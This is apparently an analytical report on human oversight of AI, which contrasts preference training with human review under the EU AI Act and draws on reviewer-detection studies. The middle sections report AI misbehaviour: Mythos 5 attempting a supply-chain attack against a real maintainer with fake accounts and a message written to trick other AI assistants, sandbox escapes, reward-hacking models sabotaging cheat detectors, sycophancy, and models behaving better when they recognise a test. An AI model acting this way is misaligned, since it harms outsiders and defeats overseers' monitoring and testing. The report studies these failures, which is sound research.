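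Baum and Laux regard legal oversight as a demanding version of the corrective role. An overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, to reduce its risks substantially. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every ranking without reading it doesn't meet this standard, even if the output requires that approval. Baum and Laux also warn that someone whose approval the process needs is part of that process and may lack the distance to judge it. If a company must give both roles to one person, they suggest that someone independent review patterns in the decisions.

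Baum and Laux's claim that an overseer, as such, is never a necessary link fits most of Article 14, but it fits the rule on biometric identification less well. That rule bars the deployer from acting until two people have confirmed the match. The Act treats this confirmation as part of the oversight measures, so a required approval can count as oversight under the Act. Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's own terms, so the rule limits how far their scheme applies to the Act but does not show that the scheme is wrong.

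A rater fits neither role for the shop's rankings, because the hiring system can rank today's applicants without the rater, and the rater cannot change the result. But Baum and Laux recognise that people can correct a system at different times. Someone may watch it live and step in, or read the logs each week and have the model retrained. In what they call the anticipatory mode, a person sets "normative constraints, authorization boundaries, or alignment parameters" before the system acts. Their example is a car that brakes too quickly in an emergency for the driver to intervene, but lets the driver set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

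The term "alignment parameters" seems like it could include preference training. Baum and Laux set three conditions that must all hold, to keep ordinary design out of the category.

| Condition for the anticipatory mode | General preference training before release | Retraining for the shop's hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| It takes place while the provider's system is in operation, and targets a live decision process | No, since the raters finish before release | Yes, if the system is already ranking the shop's applicants |
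| It is for a specific deployment context | No, since the raters judge answers for all kinds of future customers | Yes, if the training reflects this shop's jobs and rules |
| People can inspect how the system behaves in operation and revise the constraints | Only through a later version of the model, and the raters themselves cannot | Yes, if someone checks the new rankings and can order further changes |

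General preference training fails this test because it is part of design, however many people take part. Cursor's repeated training of its Tab model comes closer to passing, because the product is live and the company revises it within hours. But the training is for every programmer who uses the product, not for one particular deployment.

Retraining for the shop can meet all three conditions, but the law can be read in two ways here. On the wider reading, a team that monitors the hiring system, decides what must change and has it retrained is overseeing the system during its period of use, which lasts as long as the shop runs it. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to suit the system's autonomy and context, and the five abilities it lists apply only as appropriate and proportionate. Baum and Laux think the anticipatory mode may remain workable for AI agents that act too quickly or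 too often for anyone to check each action. Even on this reading, the overseers are the people who monitor and decide, while a rater they pay to compare 500 rankings only supplies data.

On the narrower reading, retraining can never be enough, because Article 14(4) includes the ability to override an output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system. Retraining a hiring system later does not help an applicant it has already wrongly ranked last. Baum and Laux themselves note that only someone who steps in before a decision takes effect can become necessary for that decision's outcome. Someone who sets constraints in advance works on the process as a whole.

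The narrower reading fits the text better. Proportionality may allow a provider to simplify one of the five abilities, but a system that nobody can override or stop would be hard to reconcile with the article. The wider reading still describes good practice, since overseers who can only correct individual rankings will see the same fault again. No court has had to choose between the readings, because the obligation does not apply yet.

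### Other texts that policymakers and companies rely on

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group set up by the European Commission, blur the line between preference training and human review most clearly. They define human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and add that this is often neither possible nor desirable. They define human-on-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system" together with monitoring of its operation. Preference training is human intervention during the design cycle. Raters alone would not satisfy the definition, because it also requires monitoring, but a company could easily quote only the part about design. The definition also conflicts with the usual meaning of "on the loop". Article 14 of the AI Act uses neither term.

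Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, separates human review from preference training because it applies to decisions about individuals. It gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the main exceptions, they can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. If the hiring system rejected an applicant automatically, the rejection would still be automated even if raters had helped to train the model two years earlier.

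The GDPR leaves open how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 encourages companies to appoint someone who merely confirms the machine's output, and that well-run oversight under the AI Act may protect people better. They also point to the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a bank employee who signs the letter afterwards does not necessarily change that.

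*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations that make automated decisions, assigns the planning and implementation of human intervention to "designers" and the intervention itself to "assessors". A designer at the shop might decide that a recruiter must see every rejection, and the recruiter would be the assessor. This division is useful for the argument about built-in measures because it includes the work people do in advance but doesn't count that work as the intervention itself.

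The EDPS's 2025 report accepts that human oversight can take place at different stages of a system's life, including before deployment, and someone could quote that point to support the provider's argument. But the report covers only real-time oversight, which the EDPS considers potentially the most consequential because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. For the report's purposes, oversight means that at least one person monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

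The report also warns against the reverse substitution, selling a poor system and relying on reviewers to catch its mistakes. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers had assumed that doctors would notice errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations. The EDPS concludes that oversight should complement good design and testing and cannot make up for their absence. It offers the report as practical analysis and expressly not as legal interpretation, so a provider cannot cite the report's broad opening definition as a ruling on Article 14.

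In May 2026 the EDPS followed the report with a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It uses "human intervention" in the title and "human oversight" in the text, but both refer to controls on systems that make decisions about people. The checklist treats oversight as one important control among the governance measures an organisation should have in place when it deploys such systems. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper also recommends it to companies as a concrete way to assess whether their oversight can work. One of its questions is whether the organisation has a documented governance framework. The shop could answer that question about its recruiters, but the provider's records of preference training would not help it do so.

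In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile in 2024 as voluntary guidance on managing risks. The profile mostly treats preference training and human review separately. It lists an organisation's approach to RLHF among the details to document about a model, along with architecture and training data. It puts automation bias and over-reliance under a separate risk, "human-AI configuration", which concerns how people and a system work together. But NIST uses "oversight" more loosely than Article 14 does, and includes independent evaluations of models under it. An American supplier that reports "oversight in line with NIST" may therefore mean that outside experts tested the model before release, so the shop would still have to ask who can stop a rejection email.

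## What can preference training guarantee about the next output?

A developer that has trained and tested a model can tell a customer how often the model behaved badly in the tests. A careful developer specifies the model version, its instructions and tools, the kind of input, what the testers counted as bad behaviour, and the share of runs in which it occurred. If the furniture shop learns that its agent promised the wrong sum in 1% of test emails, it can estimate how many refunds will go wrong next month, but it can't tell whether the email about the lamp will lead to one of those errors.

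### What training can achieve

Preference training affects every output without extra work for each one, because the same weights produce all of the shop's emails. The clerk reads only some of them, and only during working hours, so a lower error rate also helps people whose emails the clerk never reads.

Published tests rarely separate the effect of preference training from that of other training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a summary of the InstructGPT work, is an exception because it gives results from before and after the preference stage. Preference training raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from about 0.21 to 0.41. But it also raised the rate of made-up facts on prompts from OpenAI's customers, from about 8% to 17%. That rate was still far below the original GPT-3's 41%, because an earlier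 stage, in which the model imitated good answers, had reduced it sharply. A good result for one behaviour is weak evidence about another, even when both concern truthfulness.

Developers now publish a system card, a long report on tests and risks, with each major model. The 2026 cards show some very large improvements. Anthropic put its agents in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that this happened in 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5, released in June, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. The rate for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 3.3%.

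Preference training may have contributed to this improvement, but we cannot attribute all of the improvement to it, because the comparison is between finished models. These can also differ in their original training data, the tasks developers used for reinforcement learning, and how readily they recognise a test. The software around the model also affects what customers receive. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model, but Fable adds strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable helps fewer people to hack than Mythos does, the difference therefore comes from those safeguards rather than the model's weights.

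Opus 5.5 also shows how uneven a single model's results can be. It did well in the sandbox test, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared when it ran as an agent without its production safeguards. In longer conversations it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations, so a buyer worried about surveillance would learn little from the sandbox result.

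### From a rate to a single email

A test result is an average over the inputs in the test. Suppose the shop's agent writes refund emails and never makes a mistake when the customer returns the whole order, but promises the wrong amount in 20% of partial returns. If partial returns are more common after Christmas than they were in the test, the agent's error rate will be higher than it was in the test.

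| | December | January |
|---|---|---|
| Full returns | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| Partial returns | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong emails | 20 | 100 |
| Overall error rate | 1% | 5% |

The model was the same in both months. A developer who tested it on December's emails could truthfully report an error rate of 1%, but that figure would have been wrong for January as a whole and for any particular email in either month. The model always had a 20% chance of getting an email about a partial return wrong.

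Better training reduces these numbers, but rare errors still occur when the volume is large. If the developer cut the error rate to 0.1% for every kind of return, the shop could expect two wrong emails among 2,000, and the chance of at least one in a given month would be about 86%. Preference training also cannot bring the probability of an answer to exactly zero, so even a perfectly measured error rate gives only the probability that the next email will be wrong.

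A test with no failures has a similar limit. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as 1%, in the sense that a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. This bound is higher if the runs resemble each other, as they do when testers repeat each scenario several times.

The choice of runs matters even more for rare and serious behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, many from other kinds of test and from training. This search turned up the same three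 incidents, a fourth that Anthropic had found in the meantime, and no others as serious. The rate fell from one incident per 47,000 transcripts to one per 120 million, mainly because most transcripts in the second search gave the model no opportunity to break into anything.

Data from real use avoids some of these difficulties because the inputs come from customers. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still be nearly 100 per million. That figure also includes only the actions that monitoring detected. After one incident, Anthropic concluded that its automated monitor would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

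### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

Raters in preference training have mostly compared answers in conversations. An agent given a long task runs commands, reads the results and continues for hours, so the developer needs to know how far good behaviour in conversations carries over to such tasks.

What a model learns in training may carry over badly to other situations. In a controlled experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training, chosen because they allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. For example, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating in 12% of attempts.

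The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat-style prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a buyer who saw only the chat results would have thought the problem was solved. Training on more varied prompts reduced the misbehaviour, which suggests that the limit was in what the RLHF covered rather than in the method itself. The experiment shows that training can fix behaviour in one setting but not in another. It doesn't show how often this happens in released models, because MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately made cheating easy to learn.

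A real incident in July 2026 had a similar pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the model tries to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

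In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also wrote a message designed to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

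In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run in a simulation. During long tasks, the software replaces the record of earlier work with a summary so that the model can continue within its context window. The researchers stopped the run just before the model submitted the malicious code, then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

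After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it pursued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when they added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it went ahead in three of 25 runs. An instruction in the user's original request might have worked better than one in a summary. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they would answer that the attack would harm a real person. This result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answer and action.

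A developer who tested Mythos 5 by asking whether such an attack was acceptable would therefore have got reassuring answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training, which is meant to make it act as its developer intends, may carry over less well to long and difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. AISI had no access to information about how Anthropic trained the model, so it could not test either explanation or determine what part preference training played.

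To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, with two to five repetitions of each.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
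| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in the table mean different things. When Opus 5.5 stopped, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might succeed, and OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack, in 7% and 32% of runs. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit before they were due to end.

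These rates apply to hacking exercises, so the furniture shop cannot use them to predict refunds. The shop faces a smaller version of the same problem if it gives its agent a new tool. An agent that only drafts emails can promise the wrong sum. If the shop also lets it make bank transfers, the same mistake sends money out of the account, so each error can cost more even if the error rate stays the same. Possibly neither the developer nor the shop has tested the model with that tool.

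### When the raters' preferences are the problem

Training can also work as intended and still produce bad behaviour, if raters prefer that behaviour. The clearest example is sycophancy, flattering people or agreeing with them when they are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

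Someone who rates a flattering answer as better will choose it in a preference comparison. The experiments did not train a model on those ratings, but the formulas for RLHF show how a slight leaning among raters can become a strong one in the model. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, the starting model agrees in 20% of attempts and corrects the user in the rest, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives agreement an advantage in reward of:

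ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

The ideal result of training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, which raises the odds from 0.25 to about 1.85. The model then agrees with the mistaken user in 65% of attempts, up from 20%. With β at 0.5, the share rises only to 27%.

If raters had instead preferred the correction in 55% of comparisons, the same arithmetic would have reduced agreement from 20% to about 3% with β at 0.1. In both cases, the objective favors whatever scores higher and does not preserve the proportions in which the raters disagreed. Actual training only approximates this ideal, but OpenAI's experience with the GPT-4o update and the doubling of sycophantic agreement in a version of Olmo 3 after DPO are consistent with this amplification.

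Careful instructions and expert raters can reduce flattery, but experts do not always agree on what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, using eight criteria and a shared scoring guide. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. A value of 1 means raters agree perfectly, and a value close to 0 means one rater's score is almost no help in predicting another's. Researchers usually regard 0.40 as the minimum acceptable level.

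The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They differed systematically, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another concentrated on keeping the person engaged, and a third gave weight to cultural context. Each approach was coherent, but Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that may match nobody's idea of good practice.

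This matters for testing as well as training. When a developer reports that a model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, someone had to decide which answers were unsafe, and another psychiatrist might have counted many more. The study was small and collected ratings of single answers, so it does not establish how much psychiatrists would disagree when choosing between two. It also did not train a model on the ratings. Hiring more raters could make the average rating more precise, but it would not resolve a disagreement about values.

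### Tests that the model recognises

A test of whether a model *can* write a working program is fairly easy to interpret, because the program either works or it doesn't. Testing whether a model *will* misbehave when it has the opportunity is much harder, as UK AISI points out in an account of its alignment tests on three earlier Anthropic models. It is harder still if the model can tell a test from real work.

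Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs and suspects it is being tested in 90% of them. The same test result could then correspond to different rates of misbehaviour with customers. If suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, 1% is a fair estimate of what customers will see. But if the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 10% of runs, where the rate is 10%. If it also never suspects a test while working for customers, they will see ten times as much misbehaviour as the developer reported.

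Test awareness is the main obstacle to interpreting the recent improvement in Anthropic's models. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but it correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The later Anthropic models attacked far less but were much more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the fall in the attack rate, from 60% to almost nothing, to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the newer models' better behaviour.

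The sandbox figures for Mythos 5.2 have the same weakness. The model wrote that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate automated audit, Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity. A judging model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

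In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says that these figures leave out what readers most need, because the system card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot use the 43% to correct the 3.1% from the sandbox, especially since the two figures come from different tests.

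Awareness of being tested can also make a test exaggerate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks were still outside its assigned task.

But a model can mistake real work for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked the real maintainer. OpenAI also found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its staff's real use of a model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This is sensible because a developer who dismissed all such cases would also have dismissed the reasoning behind the July incident.

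Training may teach a model to do well in tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has just taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks. The risk is greatest if a developer trains on situations that closely resemble the tests. A buyer can ask whether the tests were kept separate from training, but even if they were, a model that has learned what tests generally look like may recognise a new one.

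### Low risk for other reasons

A developer does not need to show that a model's training was effective to correctly conclude that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that other safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment. It also acknowledged that models might be aware of being tested more often than it believed, and that some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts.

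Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

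It matters why a model's risk is low, because capabilities change quickly. If the risk is low because the model cannot carry out a complicated attack, its developer needs a new argument for a more capable successor, even one trained with equal care. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 are a small example of how the protection that comes from limited capability can disappear.

METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but required no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review concerned catastrophic harm, so it is not evidence against ordinary mistakes such as a wrong refund, which a model of modest ability can easily make.

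### What has improved since 2023

Many of these difficulties were familiar before AI agents became common. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues, sorted the method's problems into problems with human feedback, with the reward model, and with the model that developers train against the reward model. Within each group, it separated problems that better engineering might solve from more fundamental ones.

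Developers have since made progress on several of the engineering problems. DPO made training simpler, and AI judges made comparisons cheap. Where a program checks the answers, as in mathematics and programming, the result no longer depends on a tired rater noticing an error in a long calculation. But models can learn to cheat on these automatic checks, as one did in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment.

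Other problems remain much as the survey described them. A single reward cannot represent people who want different things, as the three psychiatrists did. Raters cannot reliably judge work they don't understand, so training on their choices can favour errors that are hard to see. The survey also warned that a model might behave badly in use even if every reward during training had been correct, because training examples never cover all the situations it will meet. In 2023 that mostly meant a strange answer in a chat window. By 2026, developers had given models tools, internet access and hours to work without supervision, so models met more untested situations and could do more harm in them.

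## How reliably do human reviewers catch errors?

If the furniture shop's software holds every refund email until a clerk approves it, no refund email reaches a customer without a person's decision. Preference training cannot guarantee this for any email. But holding the emails guarantees only that a clerk decides, and the clerk could approve every email without reading it. The number of wrong emails the shop stops depends on the clerk's detection rate, which is the share of bad outputs or actions shown to reviewers that they stop. The clerk cannot catch errors in emails that the shop's rule sends out unread.

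People also turn off the step in which a program waits for their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its programming agent had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off altogether.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

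The same announcement describes a direct test of the detection rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

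The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier that acts as the automatic approver in Claude Code's "auto mode", and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
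| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of the ones it caught, so adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who work with language models, argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers fail on different cases, but in Anthropic's test the testers and the classifier mostly failed on the same ones.

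Testers also got worse as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that Anthropic had already reported among its users. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the testers who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

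With so many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the testers behaved like people at work. They were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, and nothing dangerous ran when they approved the command. A programmer protecting her own company's data might check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, so it should have been easier to catch than a subtle mistake.

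Anthropic also had a reason to want this result. It published the figures to justify making auto mode the default, and it advertises that business customers who adopt it complete about 25% more code changes. This interest doesn't justify dismissing a gap of 75 percentage points, but another organisation should repeat the test with people working on their own code. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

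### What approval rates can tell

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers miss dangerous commands, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Many may have rejected a harmless plan because they preferred another approach, so the 39% is not an error-detection rate. It does show that the same people who readily approve commands are still willing to refuse something.

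Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. A harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would widen the gap regardless of how well they reviewed each action.

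### Professionals who receive wrong advice

The testers had little at stake, but professionals reviewing work in their own field also let errors through. In a small simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

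Automation bias is one explanation. In its best-known measurement in medicine, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each scan came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

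| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the scans wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts the comparison within each reader as a strength of the study but warns against applying the percentages directly to practice. The AI system was simulated, and almost a third of the later suggestions were false. Radiologists might learn to distrust such a system after working with it for months, or they might check a real system less if it made far fewer errors.

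Training people about AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

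Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points averaged over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed three was probably about twice as large.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate when given incorrect AI recommendations than when they worked unaided. The review adds that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. The clerk can check a refund in seconds if the screen shows the returned items next to the email, but might trust the draft without checking it if finding them means opening three other programs.

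### Overseers who ignore good and bad advice alike

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting sound advice from a machine. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people, who would serve as the "applicants" for jobs and loans, add up numbers under a time limit and play a game about repaying borrowed money. Each professional then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they picked had done well.

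A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI system that considered gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest used a "fair" system that ignored both characteristics. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair system that relying on it would not.

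The professionals followed both systems at the same low rate. Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. The researchers therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

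The recommendations still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one it turned into a preference for men. A weak influence can have this effect if it pushes many decisions in the same direction. The fair system did not reduce nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred.

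EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy research team, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who are free to choose. It is weaker evidence about trained overseers whose job is to find discrimination, because the researchers paid the participating professionals for picking high performers, not for making fair decisions. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

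### Where review works

Human review succeeds in some settings. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article mostly about failures, mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger, British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and the many people who spot false statements by chatbots. These examples don't provide a detection rate, because nobody counted the errors the same people missed.

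*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in real clinics that examined whether doctors copied the assessments of a chatbot that assisted with consultations. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than guessing. The doctors apparently kept making their own judgements. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not show that the doctors would have caught any.

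Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for an overseer to reduce risk:

- the power to change the outcome
- enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a problem and know what to do
- control over their own attention and actions
- the intention to do the job properly

In an emergency, the driver of an autonomous car meets all four conditions. She has a brake pedal, can see the road without relying on the car's software, has an obvious reason to pay attention and strongly wants to avoid a crash. Someone approving an agent's sixtieth command of the afternoon can block it, but may not know what it does and has stopped reading closely.

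The failures suggest that none of these advantages is enough alone. The most experienced radiologists had expertise, the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only 12 decisions to make and could freely overrule the system. But all of them saw the machine's suggestion, or could ask for it, while forming their own opinion. The driver and the doctor in the clinic had their own evidence, from the road and from the patient.

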